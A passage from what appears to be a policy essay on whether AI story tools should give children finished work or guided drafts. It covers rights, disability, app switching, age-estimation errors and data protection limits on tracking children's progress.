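An adult who gives a child an exercise instead of the finished story they asked for needs a good reason. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives this objection legal weight. Article 13 protects a child's freedom to receive and express ideas in any medium the child chooses, and Article 31 protects play and taking part in the arts. *UNICEF's Policy Brief at the World Economic Forum on Potential AI Impacts* (XUNICEF News and Views, 2023) reproduces a brief in which UNICEF described AI as a way for children to express themselves by making art, composing music and writing stories.

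The same rights can support the draft. A child who decides what the dragon does expresses more than one who receives Gus, so offering the choice can serve that expression. Asking a question doesn't take the story away, as long as the child can decline. The objection is much stronger against a rule that withholds the story until the child has tried. Such a condition can be reasonable at school, where learning is part of the purpose, but in a child's free time it turns play into work. Evidence of serious harm could justify this, but the studies so far don't provide such evidence.

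Pupils' support for a "schools mode" shows that young people don't always see limits as an imposition. But these pupils were talking about education, and a pupil who wants hints in class may still want a finished song outside school.

Disabled children have a particular interest in AI systems still being allowed to give children finished work. UNICEF's *AI for children* lists better accessibility for disabled children among the opportunities of AI. A child who can't hold a pencil may want a finished picture to put on the wall, just as any other child might. Requiring children to make an attempt first would demand more effort from this child than from classmates.

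### Children who give up or switch tools

A child who gets tired of questions can close the app and open one that writes the story at once. The first company loses a user, and the child still gets a finished story. If one child in ten gave up at each question, 90% would remain after one question and 59% after five. The real rates are unknown, but losses like these are a reason to ask a few good questions rather than one about every choice.

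The draft reduces this risk by increasing help when a child can't answer and by letting the child hand over the decision. Designers can also make the offer part of the product's appeal. A system might draw the dragon as the child describes it, so that each answer produces something. But the pictures could distract the child from the story, as seems to have happened to the child in Fan and colleagues' study who asked for 30 new pictures.

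Schools can limit switching between apps during lessons because they choose the software, but a company acting alone can't limit it at home. If a government applied the same rule to every chat app, children would have fewer places to switch to, but the government would be overruling families on weak evidence. A more proportionate rule would require companies to offer a "make it together" setting that parents can see, and let families decide when to use it.

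### When nobody knows the user's age

A rule for children seems to require a way to identify them. OpenAI estimates users' ages and places those it believes to be under 18 in its teenage version. When it isn't confident, it also uses the teenage version and lets adults prove their age. This doesn't solve the problem for a six-year-old, because the teenage version is for users aged 13 to 17.

Mistakes in identifying children matter more when children make up a small share of users. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 story requests come from children under 13, and that a system flags 90% of those requests but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 45 requests from children and 95 from older users, so only 32% of the flagged requests would come from children. If the system refused every request it flagged, most of the refusals would go to teenagers and adults.

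These mistakes matter little under the draft because answering a question takes an adult very little effort. An adult who wants a dragon story for a niece can type "you decide". A designer could apply the draft to everyone who makes a vague creative request, whatever their age, and let users turn it off. That would also avoid relying on child cues, which don't reliably make models leave more of the work to the user.

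It is less suitable for enforceable rules, because a regulator still has to decide what a company should have known about a user's age. Strict age checks could settle that, but they would make every family provide proof of age to protect children from a fairly mild risk. School products largely avoid the problem, since schools know their pupils' ages and suppliers have to state the intended age group.

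### Records of what a child can do

A model can adjust its help within one conversation using only that conversation. Fading takes months, so the system needs a record of whether the child could invent an ending in March to decide how much to help in June. Such a record could cover years of a child's stories, which often include details from real life. A child who writes about a dragon whose parents shout may be inventing, copying a film or describing home.

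Under the English standards, products should remember what learners type only when it directly supports learning or when monitoring requires it. But suppliers should also log prompts and replies, track each learner's time and report on how every learner engages with the product. They should monitor disclosures about feelings and family, and notify the school's safeguarding lead of worrying patterns. If a child repeatedly writes about shouting dragons, a quiet conversation might be appropriate, but if software treats every unhappy dragon as a disclosure, children could learn to write only cheerful stories.

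It is unclear whether a supplier could use these logs for fading. The department wants suppliers to store only the minimum needed for monitoring and safeguarding, and not to use what they collect "for any other purpose". Read strictly, this prevents a supplier from using monitoring records to decide how much help a child gets. The allowance for remembering what supports learning suggests a separate record could be acceptable. Such a record would probably count as profiling under data protection law, so the supplier would have to tell families how it works.

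Copyright creates another limit. Children own the stories they write, and the department expects suppliers to get a parent's permission before using a child's work to train models or improve products. Without that permission, a company couldn't collect thousands of children's stories to find out when to withdraw help.

Fading needs much less information than the stories contain. A system could store only whether the child made the last few choices without help, keep that record on the family's device and delete it after a month. It could help a disabled child without needing a diagnosis, because every user could have the option to choose between two possibilities. A parent or teacher could also set the amount of help by hand, and the company would then need no history.
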